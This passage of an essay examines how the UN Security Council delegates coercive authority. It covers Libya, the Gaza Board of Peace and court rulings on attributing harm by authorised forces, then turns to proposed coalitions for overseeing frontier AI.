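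The resolution authorised states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and populated areas under threat of attack. France, the United Kingdom and the United States began air strikes two days later and stopped the advance on Benghazi. NATO took command of the whole operation at the end of the month.

The dispute is about what followed. NATO aircraft went on bombing Gaddafi's forces and command centres for seven months while the rebels advanced. France parachuted weapons to the rebels despite an arms embargo the Council had imposed in February. The rebels rejected an African Union ceasefire plan that did not require Gaddafi to leave. In April, the American, British and French leaders wrote in a joint article that their mandate was not to remove him by force, but that NATO had to keep operating as long as he was in power. On 20 October a NATO strike hit his convoy as he fled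 Sirte, and rebels caught and killed him.

Russia and China said NATO had turned a mandate to protect civilians in Libya into one to change the government. South Africa, which had voted for the resolution, also complained. Many international lawyers thought the intervention had grossly exceeded its mandate, according to Brandes and Zemach (2012). A British parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that a limited intervention had drifted into a policy of regime change by the summer of 2011.

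NATO's defenders replied that civilians remained under threat as long as Gaddafi's army could shell them, as it did for months in the city of Misrata. The resolution covered the whole country and ruled out only one method, a foreign occupation force. They also argued that the resolution's reference to the arms embargo created an exception that allowed France to supply the rebels. That December, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon said that NATO had stayed within its mandate.

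The defence is convincing for Benghazi and Misrata. It's much weaker for Sirte, where the rebels were the ones besieging a city full of civilians and NATO was bombing its defenders. But the resolution's wording could support either reading, and the Council had not said who would settle a disagreement, so in practice the states doing the bombing settled it.

The reports did little to help the Council control the operation. Resolution 1973 required states to tell the Secretary-General what measures they were taking, but not to justify their reading of the mandate, which is what Bovens would regard as giving an account. Council members could complain, but France, the United Kingdom and the United States could each veto an attempt to stop the operation.

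The Council voted unanimously on 27 October to end this authorisation four days later, although Libya's new authorities had asked NATO to stay until the end of the year. So states with a reverse veto don't always use it, but these three agreed to end the authorisation only after Gaddafi was dead.

A commission of the UN Human Rights Council, a separate body, later examined 20 NATO air strikes. It found that NATO had tried hard to avoid civilian casualties but had killed 60 civilians in five of the strikes. Russia asked for an investigation in December 2011, but the Security Council never ordered one.

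### Brazil's proposal and the case for discretion

Brazil set out an alternative, which it called "responsibility while protecting", in a November 2011 paper. The name played on the "responsibility to protect", the principle that other states should act when a government fails to protect its people from atrocities. Brazil wanted states to exhaust peaceful means before using force, and then to keep to the letter and spirit of a limited mandate. It also asked for new procedures so the Council could monitor how states interpreted and carried out its resolutions. Brazil wrote that the Council "must ensure the accountability of those to whom authority is granted".

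Western governments were wary of Brazil's proposal because exhausting every peaceful option takes time, and Benghazi might have had only days. Brazil later softened this requirement. Western governments also argued that commanders need discretion, since a general cannot wait for 15 governments to agree on a target, particularly if some of them are friendly with the enemy and might pass on the plans. States might also refuse to volunteer if opponents of the war could supervise it.

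In Bosnia between 1993 and 1995, NATO air strikes needed approval from both NATO and the UN, under what was known as the "dual key". When Bosnian Serb forces attacked Srebrenica in July 1995, Dutch peacekeepers repeatedly asked for air support. Requests stalled in the UN chain of command, and only a few aircraft attacked before the town fell. Serb forces then murdered about 8,000 men and boys. The dual key was only one of many causes, but after Srebrenica it is hard to argue that a mandate is safer when a distant body must approve each strike.

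But Srebrenica is a weak answer to Brazil's request for monitoring, because the Council could have monitored NATO without approving its targets. In June 2011, for example, the Council could have asked why NATO thought arming rebels or bombing a retreating army protected civilians. The governments running the war had an obvious interest in treating monitoring and command as the same thing. The Council never adopted Brazil's procedures, and the proposal faded within a couple of years.

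The quarrel over Libya affected the Council's response to Syria. Brandes and Zemach describe a "crisis of trust" among the permanent members, which they trace to the Council's lack of control over how states carry out its authorisations. They cite the Council's failure to respond effectively to atrocities in Syria as an example of the damage. When Russia and China vetoed a resolution on Syria in October 2011, Russia's ambassador cited Libya. That was probably not Russia's only reason, since Syria's government was its ally and the draft did not authorise force. But the Libyan precedent gave Russia an argument that other governments took seriously.

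### The Board of Peace

The Council's most recent large grant of authority went to a body that is neither a state nor an established alliance. On 17 November 2025, the Council adopted *Resolution 2803 (2025)*, which endorsed President Trump's plan to end the war in Gaza. The resolution welcomes a Board of Peace as Gaza's transitional administration until the Palestinian Authority has reformed and can take over. The Board may supervise a committee of Palestinian technocrats, run reconstruction and coordinate aid. Together with participating states, it may set up an International Stabilization Force with power to use "all necessary measures".

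The vote was 13 to none, with China and Russia abstaining. The United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza, Adopting Resolution 2803 (2025)* summarises the debate. The representative of the United States, which drafted the text, said a vote against it was "a vote to return to war". Algeria's representative cited support from Arab and Muslim countries, and Panama's said that the perfect is the enemy of the good. Their case was reasonable, since the ceasefire was five weeks old, the parties had accepted the plan, and nobody else was offering troops.

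China's representative called the text "vague and unclear" about the structure and terms of reference of the Board and the force. Slovenia, which voted for the resolution, also wanted clear terms of reference, and Pakistan wanted the force's mandate clarified. The Center for Israel Education, coming from a different political direction, also observes that the force has no clear mandate on whether to fight, arrest or disarm Hamas. Under the resolution, the force must ensure "the process of demilitarizing the Gaza Strip", which could mean anything from collecting surrendered rifles to storming tunnels. The resolution also lets the Board and the force take on any "additional tasks" needed to support the plan.

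The authorisation only partly meets Sarooshi's conditions. The Council said that Gaza "threatens the regional peace". Its normal formula is a finding of a threat to international peace and security followed by the words "acting under Chapter VII", but most lawyers would probably accept this wording as close enough. The additional tasks make the objective too open-ended. The Board gives the force strategic guidance and must find its command acceptable, while Israel, the force, the United States and the plan's guarantors settle the terms of Israel's withdrawal. The Council has no role in any of these decisions.

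The Council does get a report every six months, written by the Board itself. That allows for four before the mandate expires, compared with at least a dozen a year in Bosnia. The first was due in May 2026 and the second in November. *A Veto You Can’t See*, a July 2026 opinion article by Ayesha Naz in JURIST, does not mention whether the Board delivered the first report. Naz does report that the Board held its opening session in Washington in February without the Council's other members, and that briefings there on money and troops bypassed the Council's reporting channels.

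Naz mainly objects to the Board's charter, which its members signed in January 2026, two months after the Council authorised the Board. The charter names Trump personally as chairman, with no fixed term. He invites members, can veto Executive Board decisions, chooses his successor and has the final say on what the charter means. A state that contributed more than $1 billion in the first year is exempt from the normal three-year limit on membership. In June, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators that the administration would convert the Board into an international nongovernmental organization, and that Congress could oversee only the $10 billion the United States had pledged, not another $7 billion from Gulf states.

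Naz concludes that the Board answers to its chairman "and to no one else". This is slightly overstated, since the Council can demand reports from the Board and let its mandate lapse. Naz wants three safeguards for future bodies: an end date that restores the Council's oversight, annual financial disclosure, and a transparent way of appointing leaders. Of these, Resolution 2803 has only an end date. She suggests that the Council's ten elected members insist on such safeguards, which is practical because a resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, so any seven members can block one without a veto.

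She is right that the chairman's position is unusual, because Trump could remain chairman after leaving the White House. The United States could also protect its own mandate when it led the forces in Korea and Iraq, since it held a veto on the Council. But the delegate was then a government, and a later president could have changed course. While Trump is president, he both heads the delegate and directs the American veto, so the Council cannot end the mandate early without his consent.

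Supporters see advantages in working outside the UN. JCFA's *UN Security Council Resolution 2803 and the Comprehensive Plan*, from an Israeli think tank, describes a "hybrid, non-UN" system and credits the resolution with protecting Israel by tying withdrawal to verifiable demilitarisation. Some governments will give an American-led body money and troops that they would not give the UN. Palestinians have less reason to support the arrangement, because they must live under an administration that reports to the Council and to donors but is not required to report to them. Under Grant and Keohane's participation model, that gap is the most serious defect.

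The Council gave up a great deal of control in return for a force that barely existed eight months later, so the force has had little chance so far to exceed its mandate. Officials envisaged 20,000 troops, but by July, according to JURIST, Israel had approved 200 for a pilot deployment near Rafah, and Hamas had not disarmed. Russia's representative had warned in November that none of the countries likely to send troops had agreed to enforce peace.

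### Which clauses kept control?

End dates have the best record. In June 1994, the Council authorised France to lead a humanitarian operation in Rwanda for two months, and France left on time in August despite appeals for it to stay. In Bosnia, NATO and later the European Union had to keep returning to the Council for renewal. These are only a few cases, and they may make end dates look more effective than they are, because governments that already want to leave will readily accept a deadline. Bosnia's leaders had also consented to the force. Still, a government that wants to stay has to persuade the other Council members, so an end date doesn't depend on that government's goodwill.

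Reporting duties alone gave the Council little control. The American command in Korea reported to the Council for years without giving it any say in the war, and the stricter reporting schedule for Libya also did little. Reports were more useful in Bosnia, because members knew they would soon have to vote on whether the force should continue and could use the reports to decide.

A specific prohibition seems to restrain a delegate better than a general purpose does. NATO interpreted the protection of civilians very broadly in Libya, but it never sent an occupation force, though several governments sent small teams of advisers. An occupying army would have been an obvious breach, whereas there was no clear point at which protecting Benghazi turned into helping to capture Sirte.

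Clauses about command mostly record that the Council has given it up. A unified command makes clear whose orders soldiers must follow and helps prevent accidents, but in all six mandates someone other than the Council holds that command. Naming the delegate is more useful, because the Council then at least knows whom to question. Resolution 2803 identifies the delegate more clearly than Resolution 678, which covered any state cooperating with Kuwait.

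The Gaza mandate's end date will matter most towards the end of 2027. Until then, the United States can block any attempt to revoke the mandate. To extend it, Washington will need nine votes and no Chinese or Russian veto, so other members could demand the accounts and terms of reference they did not get in 2025. They may have less leverage than this suggests, because the Board's charter lets Trump renew the Board without asking the Council. The Board dissolves at the end of 2027 unless he does so by 21 November. If he renewed it and the Council refused to extend the mandate, the Board would lose its authority in Gaza but would still exist.

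## Who is legally responsible when an authorised force does harm?

The commission that examined NATO's air strikes in Libya could not order anyone to compensate the families of civilians killed in the strikes. A family that wants compensation usually has to sue, and must first work out who the defendant should be. In Libya, the pilots belonged to national air forces, NATO ran the operation, and the Security Council had authorised it.

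Before a court asks whether an act was wrong, it decides whose act it was, a step lawyers call attribution. The answer can end the case, because courts can hear claims only against certain defendants. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, can rule against states that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights, but not against the UN, which hasn't. If a soldier's act counts as the UN's alone, the court can't hear the claim against his government, however strong the evidence against him.

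Legal responsibility is only part of accountability, as Murphy argues in *Situating United Nations Security Council Accountability* (2018). But for an injured person, a court is often the only forum that can both demand an explanation and order payment.

### The 2011 articles

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations, with commentaries* (2011) are the closest thing to a general set of rules. The Commission is a body of experts that the UN General Assembly elects to codify and develop international law.

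Article 7 deals with forces that a state places at an organisation's disposal, such as a battalion of peacekeepers. The state can still discipline and prosecute its soldiers, so the battalion answers to both the state and the organisation. The battalion's conduct counts as the organisation's act if the organisation "exercises effective control over that conduct". The organisation must have had effective control over the particular shooting or arrest, not just overall charge of the mission. Under Article 8, an agent's act still counts as the organisation's even if the agent disobeyed instructions, provided the agent acted in an official capacity and within the organisation's overall functions.

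When the Council authorises a coalition, the coalition's troops usually stay under their own commanders and not under UN control, so their acts are attributed to their states, or to an organisation such as NATO that commands them. Article 17 covers some of the cases that Article 7 does not. It makes an organisation responsible if it evades one of its own obligations by authorising members to do something it could not lawfully do itself, and they do it because of the authorisation.

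Suppose the UN is forbidden to hold people indefinitely without review, and the Council authorises a coalition to do so. Under Article 17, the UN would be responsible for authorising the detentions, even if the coalition's members broke no rule that bound them. The article would not cover a guard who beat a prisoner on his own initiative, because the authorisation was not the reason he did it.

The Commission admits that several of its articles rest on limited practice and may carry less authority than the matching rules for states. The articles are not a treaty and do not create a court, so their effect depends on whether judges choose to apply them. In the cases that follow, judges argued about Article 7 and its earlier drafts far more than about Article 17.

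### Two cases from Kosovo

In *Agim Behrami and Bekir Behrami v France* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights decided together two complaints about KFOR, the NATO-led force that the UN Security Council authorised in Resolution 1244.

On 11 March 2000, eight boys playing in the hills near Mitrovica found unexploded cluster bomblets from NATO's bombing campaign the year before. One boy threw a bomblet in the air. It killed Gadaf Behrami and blinded his younger brother. French troops led KFOR in that sector, and a French officer accepted that KFOR had known about the bomblets for months but had not made them a high priority.

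The boys' father complained to France, whose claims office replied that clearing mines had been the UN's job since July 1999. The UN later told the court that its staff could not clear bomblets whose location KFOR had not given them.

The second complaint came from Ruzhdi Saramati. In July 2001, weeks after Kosovo's Supreme Court had released him from an earlier detention, UN police phoned to say he could collect his belongings from a police station. They arrested him there on the orders of KFOR's commander, a Norwegian officer. KFOR held him for six months, and when his lawyers asked the trial court to free him, it replied that his detention was entirely KFOR's responsibility.

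Behrami sued France, and Saramati sued France and Norway. The court first decided that the UN's interim administration in Kosovo was responsible for mine clearance. Because the UN had created that administration, the court attributed the failure to clear the bomblets to the UN.

KFOR was harder, because NATO commanded it. The European Court of Human Rights said the key question was whether the Council had "retained ultimate authority and control so that operational command only was delegated". It found that the Council had, for five reasons:

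- The UN Charter allowed the Council to delegate to states and organisations.
- The power in question was one it could delegate.
- Resolution 1244 made the delegation explicitly and in advance.
- The resolution defined the mandate precisely enough.
- The force's leaders had to report to the Council.

The judges noted that a single permanent member could veto an end to the mandate (a "reverse veto"), but did not think this alone showed that the Council had lost ultimate authority.

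Saramati's detention was therefore the UN's act too. Since the UN is not a party to the Convention, the court could not judge its actions. The court also declined to examine France and Norway's actions under the Council's mandate, because that would interfere with the UN's work for peace. By a majority, it declared both complaints inadmissible without deciding whether anyone had acted wrongly.

The applicants had no other promising way to seek a remedy. The UN and KFOR had immunity in Kosovo's courts. The UN administration set up a human rights panel in 2006, but the panel could only make recommendations, had no power over KFOR, and could not consider events this old.

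### Was the court right?

Many international lawyers thought the court used the wrong test. Giorgio Gaja, who led the International Law Commission's work on the articles, wrote in 2009 that operational control mattered more than "ultimate" control, since ultimate control hardly implies any part in the act. KFOR's commander, not the Council, decided to detain Saramati. The UN also disagreed with the court. In 2008, the Secretary-General said the UN was responsible only to the extent that it had effective operational control.

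Marko Milanović and Tatjana Papić argued in *As Bad as It Gets* (2009) that the court had confused whether a delegation is lawful with whether the delegate's acts count as the authoriser's. The court's five reasons resemble Sarooshi's conditions for a lawful delegation, and the court cited him. But a lawful delegation does not necessarily make everything the delegate does the authoriser's act, just as a city can properly license a taxi firm without every crash by its drivers counting as the city's act.

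The court also treated the detention as attributable to only one party. Once it had decided that the detention was the UN's act, it did not consider whether it might also be Norway's. Liberty and JUSTICE, two British human rights groups, later suggested that the judges never asked whether the states had effective control in their own right because the applicants had argued that KFOR was the responsible body.

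The applicants might still have lost under a better test, however. The court found that NATO had effective command of the relevant operations, so on the Commission's test Saramati's detention might have been NATO's act, and NATO is not a party to the Convention either. When a Libyan man whose family had died in a 2011 air strike sued NATO in Brussels, the Belgian courts held that it was immune.

Still, the decision has serious arguments in its favour. The Council depends on states to volunteer troops, and several governments warned the court that states would hesitate to do so if they had to answer for operations they did not command. A country that lends 200 soldiers to a NATO-run force has little say in how the force works. The British government added that a regional court should not impose Europe's rules on a mission the UN had created for the whole world.

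These are good reasons to protect a small contributor from claims about decisions it did not make, but weaker reasons to treat the Council as the body that detained Saramati. The governments that made the prediction also stood to benefit from it. If the fear was that lawsuits would drive volunteers away, states could have agreed on a common fund to pay victims. This would have protected the governments that sent troops and still given the Behrami family some compensation.

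### The same argument fails in Iraq

The British government soon tried to use the Kosovo decision. *Case of Al-Jedda v. the United Kingdom* (European Court of Human Rights, 2011) recounts that American soldiers arrested Hilal Al-Jedda, a dual Iraqi and British national, in Baghdad in October 2004. British forces flew him to Basra and held him there for more than three years without charge. They suspected him of recruiting terrorists and helping to smuggle detonation equipment.

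In the lower British courts, the government accepted that he was within the United Kingdom's jurisdiction. After the Kosovo decision, it told the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, that his detention was attributable to the UN, an argument it had not made before.

The text of the resolutions gave the government a good argument. Resolution 1546 set out the Iraq force's tasks in more detail than Resolution 1244 did KFOR's. It also required quarterly reports and provided for a review and an end to the mandate, while KFOR's mandate continues until the Council stops it. If ultimate authority depends on the text of the resolution, the Council kept more of it in Iraq than in Kosovo.

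The Lords rejected the argument that the UN was responsible by four to one in December 2007. Lord Bingham pointed out that the UN had not sent the coalition to Iraq. The United States and the United Kingdom had occupied the country under their own command. Neither had disclaimed responsibility for its troops, and the UN had never accepted responsibility for them. He did not think the duty to report to the UN changed this, because "it is one thing to receive reports, another to exercise effective command and control".

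Lord Rodger dissented because he found no important legal difference between the forces in Kosovo and Iraq. The British were in Iraq before the Council authorised the force there, but he thought this irrelevant because the authorisation was in place by the time they detained Al-Jedda. He was probably right that the five reasons given in the Kosovo case also applied to Iraq, but this weakens those reasons more than it supports the British government's position.

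The Lords agreed with Al-Jedda on attribution but ruled against him because Britain's duties under the UN Charter took priority over his right to liberty. He then took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which held in July 2011 that the UN Security Council had "neither effective control nor ultimate authority and control" over the force. British officers ran the detention centre and had decided to hold him there. The Secretary-General and the UN's mission in Iraq had repeatedly protested about the use of internment, which made it hard to attribute his internment to the UN.

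The court also disagreed with the Lords about the Charter. Resolution 1546 authorised the force to intern people, but the court held that it did not oblige Britain to hold anyone indefinitely without charge. The court therefore found that Britain had violated the Convention and awarded Al-Jedda €25,000.

The judges distinguished the Kosovo decision instead of overruling it. A commentary, *Al-Jedda v United Kingdom* (2016), says the court seemed to depart from its earlier cases and accept effective control as the proper standard. The court may have been moving towards that standard, but it did not have to choose between the two tests, because it found that the UN met neither. It also said the authorisation had not made the soldiers' acts attributable to the UN or, "more importantly", stopped them from being attributable to the states that sent them. If attribution to the UN and attribution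 to a state are separate questions, the same act could be attributable to both.

### Srebrenica and shared attribution

Dutch courts developed this possibility in cases about Srebrenica. The Dutch battalion there, Dutchbat, was a peacekeeping unit under UN command, so the UN had a much larger role than in Iraq, and Article 7 applied directly.

Hasan Nuhanović was an interpreter for the UN in Srebrenica. When Bosnian Serb forces took the town in July 1995, his parents and brother sheltered in the compound of Dutchbat, the Dutch battalion of UN peacekeepers. Two days later, Dutchbat made them leave but let him stay because of his job. Serb forces killed his father and brother, and Rizo Mustafić, an electrician who worked for the battalion. Nuhanović and Mustafić's relatives sued the Netherlands, which argued that the soldiers had been acting for the UN.

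In September 2013, the Dutch Supreme Court held the state liable for the three deaths (JURIST, *Dutch high court holds state liable for 3 deaths during Srebrenica massacre*, 2013). The court accepted that the UN and the Netherlands could both have effective control over the same conduct, so the relatives did not have to prove that the UN had lost control. After Srebrenica fell, the Dutch government had taken a direct part in decisions about the evacuation. An appeal court had earlier given weight to both whether the state had ordered the expulsions and whether it could have prevented them.

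The relatives of many other victims, known as the Mothers of Srebrenica, brought a much larger case. The Dutch Supreme Court gave its final ruling in July 2019 and explained it in *Dutch State bears very limited liability in 'Mothers of Srebrenica' case* (2019). The court held that Dutchbat's acts were attributable to the UN until the evacuation began on 12 July, so the Netherlands did not have to answer for the failure to defend the town. The state had effective control once it and the UN had decided on the evacuation.

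Even for the later period, the court found only one wrong. It did not consider it unlawful for Dutchbat to help guide refugees who were outside the compound to the buses, although Dutchbat knew that Serb forces were taking the men away. The court reasoned that the Serbs would have gone on without Dutchbat's help, the men outside had nowhere to hide, and Dutchbat's soldiers were keeping women and children from being trampled.

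About 350 men were inside the compound, where the Serb forces had not seen them. Dutchbat knew the men would be at serious risk of abuse and murder if they left, and the court held that Dutchbat acted wrongfully by not offering them the chance to stay.

To decide what the state owed, the court had to estimate what would have happened if the men had stayed. Serb forces would almost certainly have found them during an inspection and done everything they could to remove them, and Dutchbat had little prospect of outside help. The court put the men's chance of escape at 10% and made the state liable for 10% of their relatives' losses.

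The appeal court had estimated the men's chance of survival at 30%, according to Rechtspraak's *The Netherlands partially liable for losses of Mothers of Srebrenica* (2017). DutchNews.nl (2019) reported that the Supreme Court's advocate general, who advises the judges, called that ruling incomprehensible. Across 350 men, a 30% chance would mean about 105 expected survivors and a 10% chance about 35. No formula could have settled which figure was right, because both courts were guessing how Serb forces would have behaved in a situation that never arose.

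The 10% measures the chance of survival that Dutchbat took from the men, not how the Netherlands and the UN should divide the blame. It would have been the same if the UN had never been involved. Attribution affected the outcome by ruling out claims against the Netherlands for anything before the evacuation.

The ruling did not set the amount of damages, though the state had paid tens of thousands of euros to several survivors in an earlier case, according to Dawn's *Dutch state accepts partial liability for Srebrenica deaths* (2019). Only the families of 350 men could claim, fewer than one in 20 of those killed in the massacre.

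### Why nobody could sue the UN

The Mothers of Srebrenica had also sued the UN, but the courts ruled that it was immune, as FENA's *Dutch Supreme Court rules the Netherlands partially responsible for Srebrenica* notes. A 1946 treaty protects the UN from every form of legal process unless it waives its immunity. The Hague's appeal court upheld that immunity in 2010, as did the Dutch Supreme Court in 2012 and the European Court of Human Rights in 2013. The European court held that an accusation of failing to prevent genocide did not remove the immunity, and that the lack of any other court did not automatically remove it either.

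The Dutch courts decided that Dutchbat's acts in the days before the evacuation were the UN's, and that nobody could sue the UN for them. The relatives therefore had no court that could consider whether the UN had behaved properly.

Immunity makes sense because the UN works in countries where the government may control the judges, and a hostile state could use lawsuits to paralyse a mission. But the 1946 treaty also requires the UN to provide another way of settling private claims. The UN's standard agreement with states that host peacekeepers provides for a claims commission, but the UN has never set one up. Instead, the UN decides most claims against itself, using internal boards for routine ones such as those from traffic accidents. In 1998, the General Assembly capped payments for injury or death at $50,000 per person and excluded harm that resulted from "operational necessity".

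### One shooting under each test

Legal responsibility depends heavily on the choice of test, as a hypothetical case shows. The Council authorises a coalition to secure a port. Country A leads the coalition, and country B sends 300 soldiers. The resolution states the purpose and requires quarterly reports, but the UN does not command the troops. A's general orders every checkpoint to fire on any car that fails to stop. B's officers run one checkpoint and are free to refuse the order, but they pass it on. One of their soldiers kills a driver who had not seen the signal to stop.

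If a court applied the reasoning from the Kosovo cases, it could attribute the killing to the UN, because the Council explicitly delegated a power, defined its purpose and required reports. The UN would then claim immunity, and neither A nor B would have to defend the order.

Under the effective control test, the UN is not responsible because it had no control over the shooting. A court looking for a single responsible state would probably choose B, whose officers ran the checkpoint and could have refused the order. The driver's family could then sue B, but the general who wrote the order would not be held responsible.

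Shared attribution allows the court to hold both A and B responsible, since one gave the order and the other could have stopped it. The court could hold the UN responsible on the same basis only if the UN also had some control over the shooting. But if the Council had approved the order to fire, and the UN could not lawfully have given that order itself, Article 17 would make the UN responsible for the authorisation, alongside the two states.

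| Test | Who answers for the shooting? | Who escapes? | Could the family sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimate authority and control | The UN | A and B | No, unless the UN waived its immunity |
| Effective control, with one responsible party | Probably B | The UN and A | Yes, if a court has jurisdiction over B |
| Shared attribution | A and B, and the UN if it shared control | The UN, if it only authorised the force | Yes, against any state within a court's jurisdiction |
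| Shared attribution, with Article 17 | A and B for the shooting; the UN for authorising the order, if it did so | Nobody who contributed | Yes, but not against the UN without a waiver |

The delegate therefore avoids responsibility if the test is formal authority, and the authoriser avoids it if the test is actual control. Only shared responsibility can cover both, and even then the delegate will usually be the only one in court because the UN has immunity.

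The family's best chance might be in B's own courts, if B were willing to answer the claim there. In July 1999, British soldiers serving in KFOR shot at a car in Pristina, killing two men and injuring others. Survivors sued the Ministry of Defence in London, and in *Bici v Ministry of Defence* (2004) the High Court held it liable. The Security Council's authorisation of the force did not prevent the claim.

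## What would happen if a coalition oversaw frontier AI?

No international body has authorised a coalition to oversee frontier AI, so no court has had to decide who would answer for such a coalition's mistakes. The UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI on 23 September 2026. France, which called the meeting, argued that AI makes it easier to obtain expertise useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks, which would bring AI within the Council's remit. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

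The UN Security Council would have to find a threat to peace under Article 39 of the UN Charter before it could authorise coercive measures. The Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* (2026) describes thinking on how AI could meet that test as underdeveloped. It adds that the permanent members lack the consensus to create even a dedicated AI body. The Stimson Center, a think tank, attributes the cautious wording of a December 2025 statement on AI by four Council members to similar divisions. On 19 November 2026, President Trump said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. As long as that is American policy, the United States would presumably veto a mandate.

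Other leaders want a new institution. In September, Finland and Norway launched an appeal signed by 22 leaders. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks UN members to explore a body that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". As *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes, the appeal is not binding and specifies no thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

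Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, inside the UN. But he wants to keep other options open in case governments reject the idea just because the UN would run it, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which relays a Politico report. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, suggested the G7 and G20 as more focused groups.

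### Coalitions of states

In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a plan for a coalition of democracies, which Ryan (2026) summarises in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*. Governments would require outside tests of models above a set level of computing power and could block any that posed an unacceptable risk. The democracies would coordinate these rules, share advanced chips with trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access to them. Amodei treats universal membership as a longer-term hope.

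In September, he told the Security Council that he also wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he proposed evaluation and verification systems for states as well.

A looser coalition, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, already exists. Nine countries and the European Union launched it in 2024 to develop testing methods and run joint tests, including the 2025 exercise in which Kenya apparently ran none of the models. The network is not backed by a treaty and cannot make a developer hand over a model, so each institute depends on its country's laws or the developer's consent for access.

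The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. The two governments' announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement gives neither country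 a right to inspect the other's developers.

Six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists the governments as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies, which include Anthropic and OpenAI, promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

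In the Paris Call, published by the Government of the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories write that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. That is true, but BetaKit could not tell how anyone would enforce the promises. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks enforcement power.

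### Coalitions of companies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in 2023. Its report on third-party assessments describes three jobs a developer might give an outside assessor. Under "confirmation", the assessor checks the developer's work, for example by repeating a test whose result fell just below a danger threshold. Under "robustness", the assessor chooses different methods and may try to break the model's safeguards. Under "supplementation", the assessor provides expertise or extra staff, which is useful but closer to consulting than to oversight.

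The report describes the limits of each job. Repeating a test may require a nearly identical model and the exact original prompts, which developers often find difficult to supply. A reviewer who reads only documents sees how the safeguards should work but may miss how they behave under stress. The Forum presents all this as current practice among its members, not as a standard they must meet. Developers decide when to bring in an assessor and how deep the assessment should go.

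Amodei's September essay also proposed that companies coordinate the pace of AI development, though Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. A developer that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, which gives companies a reason both to want such an agreement and to cheat on it.

| Coalition | Who conferred the authority? | What may it do? | Who outside it can call it to account? | How does the authority end? |
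|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's coalition of democracies (proposed) | Nobody yet; its members would | Coordinate rules, share chips and restrict adversaries' access | Members' own parliaments and courts | Presumably when members withdraw |
| Network of AI institutes | Member governments | Develop methods and run joint tests | Each institute's own government and legislature | Members can leave |
| US–China dialogue | The two presidents | Exchange views and testing practices; warn of incidents | Nobody jointly, though Congress can question American officials | Either government can stop taking part |
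| Paris Call | Its signatories | Members promise testing, warnings and shutdowns | No enforcement body has emerged | Presumably when signatories withdraw |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its member companies | Describe practices and share information | Courts and competition authorities, under general law | Companies can leave or dissolve it |
| Coordination on pace (proposed) | Nobody yet; the companies would | Slow development together | Courts and competition authorities | Any company could speed up again |

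Every coalition in the table authorises itself, or would do so. No outside body set their terms, so none can revoke them. The Security Council is at least separate from the states it authorises, even if some of them sit on it.

### Why not wait for the United Nations?

Supporters of coalitions can point to small groups that have moved quickly before. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, by a former OECD chief of staff, cites the International Energy Agency, founded in 1974 after an oil shock, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which a few governments set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. In both cases, governments started with what the body needed to do instead of looking for the perfect institution.

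Another argument for a coalition is that expertise is concentrated. In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil thinks a joint AI research centre might work better as a project of like-minded, technologically advanced countries, or even a consortium of companies, than as a UN body. His point about expertise applies to inspection too, since few governments employ people who could test a frontier model. But he was writing about research, where a coalition doesn't have to judge its own members.

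A coalition could also deadlock. Nabil expects a general AI agency to struggle because governments don't agree on what the long-term dangers are, whereas even rivals mostly agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is bad. In November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the resolution opposes control of AI by a small group of countries and companies and leaves out military uses. If governments can't agree on a resolution that leaves out military uses, they are unlikely to agree soon on who may inspect OpenAI.

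The same vote shows why a coalition of rich countries would meet resistance. Ryan argues that a pandemic started with AI's help would also reach countries outside the coalition, and that people will not readily follow rules they had no part in writing. Many developing countries have weak cyber defences and few spare hospital beds, yet he says they appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients of benefits. In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, Oweke makes a related complaint about cancer-detection software already in use. Software trained on patients in rich countries misdiagnoses people elsewhere, and the countries where it fails had little influence over how companies built it. Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, wants the UN to coordinate the rules because every country has a voice there.

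Ryan also says that a closed coalition would struggle with verification, because inspectors need access wherever the risks are, not only among their allies. This argument is weaker against a coalition that included the United States, because it could inspect most of the leading developers, though not the Chinese ones. It is stronger against the Paris Call, which neither the US nor the Chinese government backs.

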